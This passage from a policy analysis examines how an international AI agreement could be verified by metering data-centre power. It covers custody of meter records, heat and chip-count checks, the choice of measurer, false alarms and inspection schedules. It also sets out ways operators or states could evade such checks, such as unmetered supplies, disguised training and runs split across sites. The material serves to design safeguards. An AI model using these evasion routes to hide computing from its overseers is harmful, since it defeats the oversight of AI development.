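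Both sides should keep their own copy of the signed records. If either side altered its copy, the signature check would fail, and if it deleted any records, the other side could find the gap by comparing copies. Each side could also run the same published program on the same records and compare results. If the results differed, they could check whether the files or the programs were different. The program's settings and any reference recordings need the same protection as the readings. More sensitive data would need an information barrier, which has its own custody problem.

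### Electricity that bypasses the meter

The verifier must also establish that all the electricity reaching the computers passes through a meter, because even perfect records from one cable don't show whether power is also arriving through another.

*How to Catch a GPU* recommends combining power monitoring with satellite and aerial surveillance to catch operators who generate their own electricity. If an agreement gives inspectors access to the site, they can also trace the cables from the grid connection, generators and batteries to the computer halls, and fit a meter wherever power enters.

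The best time to inspect the cables is during construction, before walls and floors cover them. The IAEA already checks the designs of nuclear facilities and visits them while they are being built to make sure they contain no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for hidden rooms in data centres, and inspectors could check the cables on the same visits. At existing sites, inspectors would have to rely more on drawings and on opening up parts of the building.

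Inspectors can compare meters at different points. The site meter's reading should equal the sum of the meters further in, plus the losses between them. If someone adds a cable between the site meter and the inner ones, the totals no longer match. The uncertainty in the losses limits how small a difference inspectors can notice. Mughees and colleagues put distribution losses at 2–3%, so at a 100 MW site the losses are uncertain by about 1 MW, enough for roughly 700 chips. The comparison also can't reveal a supply that enters the building separately and bypasses every meter.

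Heat can reveal that kind of supply, because the electricity turns into heat whichever cable it came through. In a water-cooled hall, inspectors can calculate:

heat removed = water flow × heat capacity of water × temperature rise

If 2,000 litres of water pass through the hall each second and warm by 10 °C, they carry away about 84 MW of heat. If the hall's electricity meter shows only 70 MW, either another source is supplying the other 14 MW or one of the instruments is wrong.

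The heat check is less precise than the electricity meter. A 2% error in the heat measurement would be about 1.7 MW in this example, enough to power 1,200 chips. Water and equipment also store heat, so inspectors should compare totals over days instead of minutes. Halls cooled with outside air are harder to check because inspectors would have to measure a large and uneven airflow. Even so, the heat check is useful for detecting a large unmetered supply. The flow and temperature sensors need their own chain of custody, or the operator could alter their readings to make the two totals agree.

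Inspectors can also check the meter against a count of the chips. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors with access could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Suppose they find 59,500 H100s, which need about 83 MW when fully busy, including their share of other equipment. A meter reading of 40 MW while the chips appear busy would be suspicious. The count would miss chips in a hidden room, but their heat might still be detectable if they share the cooling system.

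### Tested measures and borrowed ones

Researchers have tried very few of these custody measures on AI hardware. They have clamped sensors to GPU cables and compared chips' built-in sensors with external meters, but the hosts were cooperative. For example, the hardware firm Amodo hosted the GPU in Kimpson's experiment. These tests support the underlying physics and the detectors' performance, but they don't show how long a meter would withstand tampering by a determined operator.

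| Measure | Experience with AI hardware | Experience elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| External sensor on a GPU's supply | Laboratory tests by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp | Not needed |
| Comparison with an external meter | Yang's tests on NVIDIA chips | Utilities check meters against reference instruments |
| Jointly vetted meters, with some dismantled at random | Proposed by Baker and colleagues | Chipmakers already dismantle chips to study failures |
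| Seals on measuring equipment | Borrowed by analogy | Routine in IAEA inspections |
| Authenticated data from unattended equipment | Borrowed by analogy | Routine in IAEA monitoring |
| Cameras | Data centres use them for their own security | The IAEA uses them for surveillance |
| Design checks during construction | Borrowed by analogy | An IAEA practice |
| Comparison of heat and electricity | Outside estimates of cooling capacity, such as Epoch AI's | Standard physics, but untested as a treaty check on data centres |

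Nuclear inspections are an encouraging precedent for site meters. The IAEA carried out 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities in 2009. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. This is probably an undercount, but it includes many sites without AI chips. A few sealed meters at each site would mean thousands of devices, fewer than the seals the IAEA checked in 2009.

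Custody becomes much harder as the sensors move closer to the chips. The 100 MW site alone would need 59,500 probes to cover every chip, about twice the number of seals the IAEA checked worldwide in 2009. Baker and colleagues estimate that an agreement might require millions of sensors if it aimed for small errors, though using one per rack would greatly reduce that number. Someone would have to vet, install, seal and recheck every sensor. The nuclear precedents are only partly comparable, because the IAEA mostly seals containers and instruments that can be left undisturbed for long periods, while data-centre technicians frequently open racks to replace failed parts.

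## Who should do the measuring

A sealed meter with signed records can show that nobody has altered a reading since the meter took it. A foreign government receiving the reading still has to trust whoever chose which cable to meter, attended the inspections and sent the records. Six parties could plausibly do these tasks: the operator, an auditor the operator pays, the electricity utility, a national regulator, a rival state or an international inspectorate.

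### The same reading from six sources

Suppose an agreement forbids large training runs at a site. A meter at the site takes two readings a second for 30 days. The readings average 80 MW, and the detector finds no training rhythm in them. Under the earlier assumptions for H100s, 80 MW could run about 47,600 chips, which could do nearly half of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in 30 days. A foreign government receives the readings with a report that the site complied, and has to decide how far to believe the report.

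It should ask what the same reporter would have sent if the site had been cheating. Bayes' rule puts this into numbers, where a clean report is one that finds no violation:

odds of compliance after the report = odds before × (chance of a clean report if the site complied ÷ chance of a clean report if it cheated)

Suppose the government initially sees a 20% chance of cheating, so the odds of compliance are 4 to 1, and honest sites always get clean reports. If the reporter would send a clean report whatever happened, the fraction equals 1 and a clean report leaves the odds unchanged. If the reporter would expose half of all cheating, a clean report raises the odds to 8 to 1 and lowers the chance of cheating to 11%. If it would expose 95%, the odds rise to 80 to 1 and the chance of cheating falls to about 1%. Nobody has measured these exposure rates for AI verification. No reporter can expose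 cheating that left no evidence in the readings or records it had, so the physical limits described earlier apply to all six.

The table compares the six in typical cases. Its entries are judgements, and the reasons for them follow.

| Measurer | Legal right of entry | Technical skill | Independence | Access to secrets | Credibility with a distrustful government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Complete | Highest | None | Already has them | Very low |
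| Paid auditor | By contract | Can hire specialists | Weak while the operator pays | Wide, under a confidentiality agreement | Low to moderate |
| Utility | Usually limited to its own equipment | High for power, low for AI | Good if privately owned | Little beyond the site's load | Moderate for energy totals |
| National regulator | Whatever domestic law grants | Depends on its budget | From the operator, but not from its own government | Wide, but they stay in the country | Low if it suspects the state itself |
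| Rival state | Only by agreement | High in the United States and China | Complete | The most dangerous | Complete for its own readings |
| International inspectorate | By treaty | Would have to recruit | Good if no state dominates it | Wide, unless an information barrier limits them | Highest for most states |

### The operator

An operator can measure its own site without anyone's permission. It already has meters, knows which chips it installed, and reveals no secrets by reading its own data. Reporting could begin almost at once, whereas the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years. In its brief, the Board suggests starting with other techniques, such as self-reporting and cryptographically protected audit trails, but adds that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight.

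The operator's clean 80 MW trace gives a distrustful government almost no evidence of compliance, because a cheating operator would send the same one. Sending it does commit the operator to a precise claim that later evidence could contradict. A government should also take a self-reported violation seriously, since few companies would invent one.

The situation is a little better when the operator is a cloud company and the AI developer is its customer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks check their customers for money laundering and airlines check passengers. Cloud companies would secure the machines, record their use, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. The paper argues that billing information and basic data on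 hardware use, most of which cloud companies already have, could show a workload's type and how much computing it used. It lists resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem.

The United States began to move in this direction with Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. It would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The UN brief describes an international version, in which a developer would notify its host government or a designated international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would check the notification before providing the machines.

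The arrangement is weakest for the developers that matter most, because some run their own data centres and others have close ties to a cloud company, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic has with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover these cases too, so that a company can't escape them by calling its usage internal. But the cloud company would still have an interest in what it reported. Its report of 80 MW would be some evidence if the customer were an ordinary start-up, but much weaker evidence if the cloud company owned part of the customer.

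### A paid auditor

A specialist auditor can see confidential records under contract, work in several countries and start work before any legislature acts. The most detailed plan for using one comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants AI companies to slow the development of more capable systems. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 10 November 2026) argues that companies should regularly report how they divide their computing between research, safety work and customers. Third-party auditors would check the reports.

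A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

1. The company logs every workload in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), with details such as the user, chip type, time and data.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit, sorts the work into categories and estimates how much computing was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of a random sample of projects.
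4. An auditor verifies the disclosure.

The most important category is capabilities research, which includes any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. In an illustration by Dean and Larsen, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its computing for this research, and one that is slowing down uses 20%. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal consequences. They would first add them to the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and later move them into financial reports or regulation.

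They don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure, but this is an estimate for a system that nobody has operated. If the estimate means that up to 6% of a company's computing could be in the wrong category, a company with a million H100s could misreport 60,000 of them. That is about as many as the 100 MW site in the earlier example has, and that site could finish a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in seven weeks.

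Lifland divides the auditor's job in two. The auditor has to establish that the computing it can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company has no hidden computing elsewhere. Dean and Larsen's log has no column for electricity, but a power meter could help with hidden computing at a known site. If all 47,600 chips in the example ran for 30 days, the company would log about 34.3 million GPU-hours. At 1.4 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2:

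34.3 million GPU-hours × 1.4 kW × 1.2 = about 57,600 megawatt-hours

A steady 80 MW for 30 days comes to the same total. If the company had logged only 30 million GPU-hours, these would account for 50,400 megawatt-hours, and the auditor would need an explanation for the other 7,200 (12.5% of the total). The comparison would miss smaller gaps, since a 0.05 error in the PUE would shift the result by about 4%, and idle chips use less than 1.4 kW. It would also miss computing that the company rents elsewhere, which Dean and Larsen list among the ways to defeat the system.

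Payment is the auditor's main weakness. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* bases its argument on incentives rather than technical objections.

Scholl compares AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could take its business to a more lenient agency. Penalties for bad work were small or came years too late. Scholl also cites the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who paid a fine of just $745,000.

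This objection applies more strongly to judgements than to meter readings. A second auditor can recheck a signed power record and get the same answer, so an auditor who misreports one risks being caught. An auditor deciding whether a project counts as capabilities research has much more room to please a client. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company could misclassify such work without explicit deception. An auditor would be more independent if the parties to the agreement chose it and paid it from a common fund.

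The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also covers an external auditor, along with internal controls, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A voluntary accord gives nobody a legal right to read a meter, so the auditor would see power data only if the company agreed.

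If the 80 MW report comes from a reputable auditor with full access, it is fair evidence that the company's records are consistent with its meter. It is much weaker evidence against cheating backed by a government. Neither China nor the United States has much reason to rely on an auditor that the other's laws could silence.

### The electricity utility

The utility could provide an outside check more cheaply than anyone else, because it already has a meter on the supply and a right to maintain it. It would learn almost nothing new about the operator. Its interests also conflict with the operator's, because the operator wants a low bill.

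Billing data are recorded too infrequently to show a training rhythm. The foreign government could learn from them only that the site took 57,600 megawatt-hours from the grid, which would support a claim about capacity. The utility could install a meter that takes readings more often, but its staff would still know little about AI workloads.

The utility is most useful as a check on the operator's reported consumption. An operator that understated its consumption would also need the utility to falsify the operator's bills, which would then not match the utility's own records of how much power it bought or generated. This check is much weaker when the state owns the utility.

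### A national regulator

A regulator can have powers that no auditor or utility has, such as entering a site without the operator's consent, demanding documents and imposing fines. Having a regulator do the measuring also keeps the operator's secrets within the country. But a regulator has these powers only where a legislature has granted them, and recent AI laws and bills focus on models and risk management.

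The FRONTIER Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require reports to the Department of Commerce. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes three of the bill's obligations, none of which covers power data. Developers would have to publish how they review risk assessments before using a model internally, send the department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from that use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

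The European Union comes closer. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document the computing used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission, whose enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026, can demand the documents, request access to a model to evaluate it, and ask for other information it needs to assess compliance, which might conceivably include a power trace. But the only energy figure the Act specifically requires is a total for each model, which can be an estimate, and the Commission's powers over models don't include putting a meter on a data centre. The energy-reporting laws described earlier do cover data centres, but they produce only annual figures.

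Expertise also costs money. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. A regulator could also start with export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for, which could be ready in about a year. Exporters, accredited auditors or the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, could carry out the checks. Avellar and Grunewald think the same mechanisms could help to monitor a future international agreement.

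A regulator's main weakness is that it answers to its own government. Suppose the foreign government sees a 20% chance of cheating, split equally between a company cheating alone and a state ordering it to cheat. If the regulator would expose 90% of the first kind and none of the second, a clean report reduces the total suspicion only to 12%, and ten-elevenths of that is suspicion of the state. The foreign government could conclude little more from the regulator's 80 MW report than that the company probably isn't deceiving its own authorities.

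*How to Catch a GPU* assumes that domestic enforcement works and doesn't consider how the United States and China would check each other's. It also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification before technical ones do.

### A rival state

A government trusts a meter that it owns, helped to install and reads itself, because it doesn't have to wonder whether the person reporting the data is protecting the operator. For the 80 MW site, it could conclude that the metered supply averaged 80 MW and showed no rhythm typical of training. That conclusion would be subject only to the technical limits and to whether the meter had been kept secure.

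Rivals have accepted on-site access before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years. It required the host's consent, as on-site metering would. Without that consent, a country would have to rely on national technical means such as satellites.

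Having the rival on site also poses the greatest risk to the operator's secrets, and the rival's accusations are the hardest for other countries to judge. If Washington announced that a Chinese site's power trace showed prohibited training, Beijing could say that Washington had invented the evidence. A third government should give more weight to a rival's report that it found no violation than to its accusations, because the rival had every reason to look for one. Signed records held by both sides would settle what the meter recorded, though the two sides could still disagree about what the readings mean.

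Current US–China diplomacy is a long way from mutual inspections. The two governments' statements after their September summit, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the next phase of talks cannot be expected to produce even a mechanism for agreeing on red lines.

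### An international inspectorate

An international body could give every party the same report, made to the same standard, and could employ inspectors from both rival states. A government that distrusted the operator, its regulator and its rivals might still accept the result. If the body controlled the meter and had tested the detector on site, a foreign government could reasonably treat the 80 MW trace as strong evidence that no large, synchronised training run took place on the metered supply.

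No such inspectorate exists for AI. Its founders would have to agree on its authority, recruit people who understand both chips and power systems, and prevent them from passing secrets to their home governments. According to the UN brief, verification built into hardware is particularly attractive when the parties can't find an auditor they all trust. But hardware wouldn't remove the need for staff, since three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on personnel. An employee might be more willing to report a state-backed violation to an international body than to that state's own regulator.

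Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, a September 2026 proposal by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, concerns the use of AI in national security. The Straits Times describes its measures as red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over serious cyberattacks and a military hotline. None of these involves measuring data centres, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed them. The title of the newspaper's article, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, could suggest support for an inspectorate because "safeguards" is a term associated with nuclear inspections.

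Work on verification itself is at an earlier stage. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues discussed approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure in November 2026. They concluded that finding arrangements both the US and China could accept would require more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

### National accounting and international inspection

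Nuclear safeguards avoid having to choose a single measurer. In a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the plant operator measures its nuclear material and keeps the accounts. A national authority, which has legal power over the operator, oversees those accounts and reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors then compare the reports with the plant's records and take measurements of their own. The central calculation is a stock balance:

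material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 508 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain it.

The same division of work would suit data centres, because the operator has the best data, the regulator can compel it to report, and inspectors from outside the country can check both. The stock balance also suits chips well, because inspectors can count them and compare the total with deliveries and disposals.

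The nuclear inspection model doesn't fit computing. Inspectors who miss a month at a nuclear plant can still measure the material that remains, but finished computing leaves no stock to measure, so they would have only the month's meter records and whatever files the operator kept. Computing work can also move between countries almost instantly, whereas nuclear material has to be physically shipped, and the states at both ends can report the shipment. An American company might run a job in the Gulf for a customer in Asia, and an agreement would have to specify which country accounts for it.

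Nuclear plants need a licence to operate, so a national regulator usually already has the right to enter them. Few governments license AI computing, so most would have to pass new laws to give inspectors access to private data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, because its inspectors routinely visit privately owned chemical plants. The American law that implements it allows officials to seek a warrant if an owner refuses entry.

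The nuclear precedent is also weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their civilian plants under voluntary agreements that cover only the facilities each government offers. An AI agreement on those terms would let each government leave out the sites its rival most wanted to inspect.

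China's civil nuclear industry still offers some encouragement. International inspectors work there alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post on how AI treaties might fail. Both Chinese bodies operate within ministries led by the Communist Party. The post describes true regulatory independence as unrealistic in China, but argues that competence, transparency and oversight are achievable and that international inspection can build on them.

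Argentina and Brazil combine inspections by a rival with inspections by an international body, so neither country has to rely on the other's regulator. Since 1991, they have run a joint agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, while the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out its own checks in both countries.

Under a similar arrangement for the 80 MW site, the operator would declare its work, and the regulator would check the declaration against the utility's bills and a count of the chips. A joint inspectorate would control the meter and report whether the trace matched the declaration. The domestic checks would be good at catching a company that acted alone. If the operator's records, the regulator and the utility each had an independent 50% chance of exposing the cheating, all three would miss it only 12.5% of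 the time. But if the state had ordered the cheating, all three could fail together, and more domestic checks wouldn't help. The foreign government's confidence would then depend almost entirely on the joint inspectors and their access.

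## Designing the rules, alarms and inspections

The wording of an agreement determines what the verifier has to measure. If a site has to stay switched off, an ordinary electricity meter can supply most of the evidence. If the site may serve models to users but not train large ones, the verifier needs faster readings and some knowledge of what the machines are running. The agreement also needs a procedure for handling alarms, because a detector monitoring many compliant sites will sometimes raise a false alarm.

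### Three rules for one site

The table compares three possible rules: a shutdown, a limit, and a ban on large training runs. A limit can apply to power or to computing, so it has two rows.

| Rule | Reading | Access | Supporting evidence | Breach that could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site must be switched off | Monthly energy total | Meters on every supply | Chip counts, sealed circuit breakers, thermal images | A few hundred chips running on the power allowed for lighting and security |
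| The site must stay below a power limit | Average power every 15 minutes | Meters on every supply | Utility bills, fuel records for on-site generators | Use of power that bypasses the meters |
| The site must stay below a computing limit | Total energy, metered close to the chips | The declaration, plus code and data for re-runs | Chip types, number formats, clock speeds | Hidden work up to the hidden-compute bound |
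| The site may serve models but not train large ones | At least two readings a second, taken between any batteries and the chips | The declaration, plus visits to make reference recordings | Re-runs of declared work, limits on network traffic | Well-disguised training, or one site's share of a run spread over many |

A shutdown rule should require the chips to be off, because the power draw of idle chips varies enough to hide some computing. In Vadari's tests, opening a session raised an idle H100's power draw by about 50 watts. Across the 59,500 H100s at the 100 MW site in the earlier examples, that is about 3 MW, enough to run roughly 2,100 of them. Those chips would need almost four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A site that is fully off still uses some electricity for lighting, fire protection and security. If the agreement allowed 0.5 MW for this and the operator secretly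 used all of it for computing, it could run about 300 chips, which would need 27 years to perform the same number of operations.

The bigger risk is that the operator moves the chips to a site without a meter. Scher and Thiergart propose security cameras mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in their data centres.

A power limit is almost as easy to check but restricts much less. If the 100 MW site could use only 50 MW, its H100s would need 98 days for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 16-bit format. A site with B200s working in 8-bit format could do the same run in 29 days without exceeding the limit.

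A computing limit is closer to what the parties care about, but the verifier can only estimate the amount of computing. The parties could allow for this by setting the limit below what they can tolerate. If they can tolerate 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the verifier might miss 30% of the total, they should investigate once it has found 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Honest operators would then lose 30% of their allowance.

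If a site is only allowed to serve models, the parties could physically restrict its network as well as metering its power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists interconnect limits, which restrict how much data can flow between groups of chips, among the possible controls at a data centre. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the updates that chips must exchange to train a large model together.

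Suppose the 128 chips generate 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each. That is 0.4 megabytes a second, so a limit of 1 megabyte a second would leave room to spare. A full set of updates for a model the size of Llama 3 405B, at two bytes per parameter, is 810 gigabytes:

810 gigabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 810,000 seconds, or about 9.4 days

Ordinary training exchanges these updates every few seconds, so the limit would make it impractical. A group of chips could still train a model on its own, but a group of 128 H100s would need about 63 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

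The margin could shrink, since compressing the updates a hundredfold would reduce the 9.4 days to a little over two hours, and some training methods exchange updates only occasionally. The limit also wouldn't prevent answers generated for reinforcement learning from being used to train a model elsewhere, because they are text and could be sent over the slow connection. Scher and Thiergart still consider bandwidth limits especially promising, because operators could probably introduce them with minor changes to existing technology and without showing inspectors any code.

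### The arithmetic of false alarms

A training detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would go off about 2.9 times a day at one honest site and 288 times a day across 100 such sites. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, the verifier would need 36 people working eight-hour days just to handle the false alarms.

Combining a whole day's readings into one test makes the workload manageable. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day-long observation, 100 honest sites produce:

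100 × 0.001 = 0.1 false alarms a day, or one every ten days

This is about the rate that Kimpson and colleagues designed their combined test to achieve, if the verifier restarts it every day.

Even at this rate, most alarms would be false. Over a year, 100 sites would produce about 36 false alarms. If one site broke the rule that year and the detector caught it once, a government that treated every alarm as proof of a breach would be wrong about 36 times out of 37.

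The verifier could wait for alarms on two days in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance of two in a row at a given site would be one in a million, and 100 sites would produce such a pair about once in 27 years. But waiting would not remove false alarms caused by unusual but permitted work. An honest company might spend a week evaluating a model on a long, repetitive set of questions and set off the detector every day.

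The parties could measure the actual false-alarm rate in a trial period in which alarms had no consequences. In 90 days, 100 sites would provide 9,000 day-long observations. At the designed rate of 0.1%, about nine would raise an alarm. If 90 did, the actual rate would be nearer 1%, unless several sites were cheating. The parties would then have to adjust the detector or visit the sites responsible for the alarms.

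### From an alarm to a finding

When nuclear inspectors observe something unusual that might indicate diversion of nuclear material, they call it an anomaly and look for an innocent explanation before drawing a conclusion. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) notes that the agency's statute gives its Board of Governors the power to act on possible non-compliance, so the inspectors don't decide on the response.

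An AI agreement could use a similar sequence, in which each step is more intrusive than the one before:

1. The operator explains what the site was running when the alarm occurred and preserves the relevant logs, code and data.
2. The verifier checks a second sensor, such as a meter nearer the chips or a monitor on the hall's cooling water. This can expose a faulty meter or locate the machines responsible.
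3. A trusted cluster re-runs a sample of the declared work. The verifier checks whether the results match and whether the work produces a similar power trace.
4. Inspectors visit the site to count chips, check the seals and wiring, and interview staff.
5. The governments decide whether the remaining evidence amounts to a breach and how to respond.

The order of follow-up steps should depend on which rule a site appears to have broken. If a site that is supposed to be off draws 20 MW, it has no declared work to re-run, so inspectors should visit as soon as a second sensor confirms the reading. A site that exceeds its power limit for 15 minutes may only need to provide an explanation.

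Screening saves a lot of visits. If each of the first three steps clears 70% of the false alarms that reach it, only about one of the 36 false alarms a year would lead to a visit. But screening can also clear real violations. If each step wrongly cleared 10% of those that reached it, 27% would never reach an inspector. The verifier should therefore keep the records of cleared alarms and visit a few of those sites at random.

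The sequence also has to finish before the violation does. If the alarm comes on the first day of a 49-day training run and the first four steps take two weeks, the run will be about 30% complete when the governments meet. A site with B200s working in 8-bit format could finish an equivalent run in about two weeks. The agreement could require the operator to stop the disputed work during an inquiry, but stopping everything would be expensive for an honest operator. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, idling the site's 59,500 chips for two weeks would cost about $40 million. A more sensible rule would require a pause only after the second sensor or the re-run has failed to explain the alarm.

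An operator might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself, and that the other parties could presume it indicates a more serious one, as parties do in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such rules, a cheating operator could stop the inquiry at the first step.

In his War on the Rocks article, Daley describes a secretariat that could run the procedure, governed jointly by the United States and China. It would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request "managed access" if the evidence suggested a breach. In arms control, this means a visit in which the host may cover or remove sensitive items, as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and on its consequences, which would make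 it harder for either to change the standard once it knew whom the evidence incriminated.

### How many visits are enough

Daley uses the test-ban talks of 1963, described earlier, to show that the acceptable amount of doubt is a political choice. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty the government would accept, rather than a seismologist's calculation.

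Suppose the earlier steps leave ten unresolved alarms a year, one of them caused by a real violation, and inspectors choose at random which to investigate. Three visits a year have a 30% chance of including the violation, and seven have a 70% chance. If the country cheats once a year for five years, its chance of escaping every time is 17% with three visits a year and 0.2% with seven.

But no one can calculate whether 30% is enough. It might deter a government that would suffer badly from exposure, while one that expected a decisive advantage from a single secret model might accept a 70% risk of being caught. The host must also consider that seven visits give a rival more than twice as many chances to spy as three. Better screening can narrow the disagreement over visits. If the earlier steps left only three unresolved alarms, three visits would cover them all.

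The parties also have to decide how often inspectors make routine visits, which don't depend on an alarm. With visits on a fixed schedule every 90 days, an operator could fit a 49-day run between two of them. Unannounced visits at random times avoid this problem. If they occur at a constant average rate, the chance that at least one falls during a run is:

chance = 1 − *e*<sup>−(length of run ÷ average gap between visits)</sup>

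| Average gap between visits | Chance of a visit during a 49-day run | Chance of a visit during a 15-day run | Visits a year at 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 42% | 15% | 406 |
| 30 days | 80% | 39% | 1,217 |
| 14 days | 97% | 66% | 2,607 |

The last row would mean more inspections at 100 data centres than the IAEA carried out at 518 nuclear facilities in 2009. Inspectors may also fail to recognise a run even if they are on site while it happens. A trusted meter reduces the number of visits needed because it records power use between visits. Inspectors would then visit mainly to check the meter and renew the reference recordings, and the frequency of visits can depend on how long those recordings remain reliable.

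### Power as one part of a larger system

The main proposals for verifying an AI agreement all combine several kinds of evidence, but they rely on power measurement to different degrees.

Baker and colleagues give it the largest role. They divide verification into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared computing. Power readings mostly help with the second task, at data centres the verifier already knows about. Their six layers are:

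- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network connections between chips
- analogue sensors such as power meters, combined with re-runs of declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer, once fully developed, is meant to verify compliance without the others, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six. The layers are not completely independent, though, because the analysis of both network taps and power sensors relies on trusted clusters. Someone who corrupted a cluster might defeat both layers at once.

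The layers that depend on people have different weaknesses. If 100 employees know about a violation and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 employees, it falls to 33%. A state violating the agreement would therefore try to keep the group small and choose loyal people, who might also watch one another. For this reason, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, while Scher and Thiergart expect them to work. Both note that these programmes have strong precedents. The programmes also need no new hardware.

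Scher and Thiergart rely less on power. Their plan is to find the chips by inspecting data centres and monitoring the supply chain, then exclude sites that couldn't contribute to a large run. Each remaining operator keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier confirms as much of the register as it can, using re-runs, bandwidth limits or power readings, then checks whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

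This last check becomes much stricter as the number of sites grows. With H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak, a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run takes:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.989 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 3,600) = about 70 million chip-hours

If operators can divide a run among sites, the unconfirmed total across all sites has to stay below 70 million. The table assumes 59,500 H100s at each site and accounts that cover 90 days.

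| Sites | Chip-hours available | Share the verifier has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129 million | 45% |
| 10 | 1.29 billion | 95% |
| 100 | 12.9 billion | 99.5% |

Existing power measurements are far too imprecise to confirm 99.5% of the computing at 100 sites. They could still help if bandwidth limits prevented the sites from working together, since the verifier could then apply the 45% requirement to each site separately.

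Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, is the most ambitious of the three. Its author Daniel Kokotajlo discusses how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Both countries would first locate the world's AI chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, large data centres would be easy to find because they use as much electricity as power plants produce, and sales records would lead to most of the rest. They would then move the chips to licensed sites that auditors from either country could inspect.

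*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the same blog defending the plan, lists its main rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections. Any site that trained models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely. The post concedes that this technology might not be ready in time and suggests cruder kill switches until it is. A power meter could provide a simple check that a halted site had stopped.

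The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Meters at licensed sites would not detect the remaining 1.5%. For every ten million H100s in the world, that is 150,000 chips, which together could finish a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in about 20 days.

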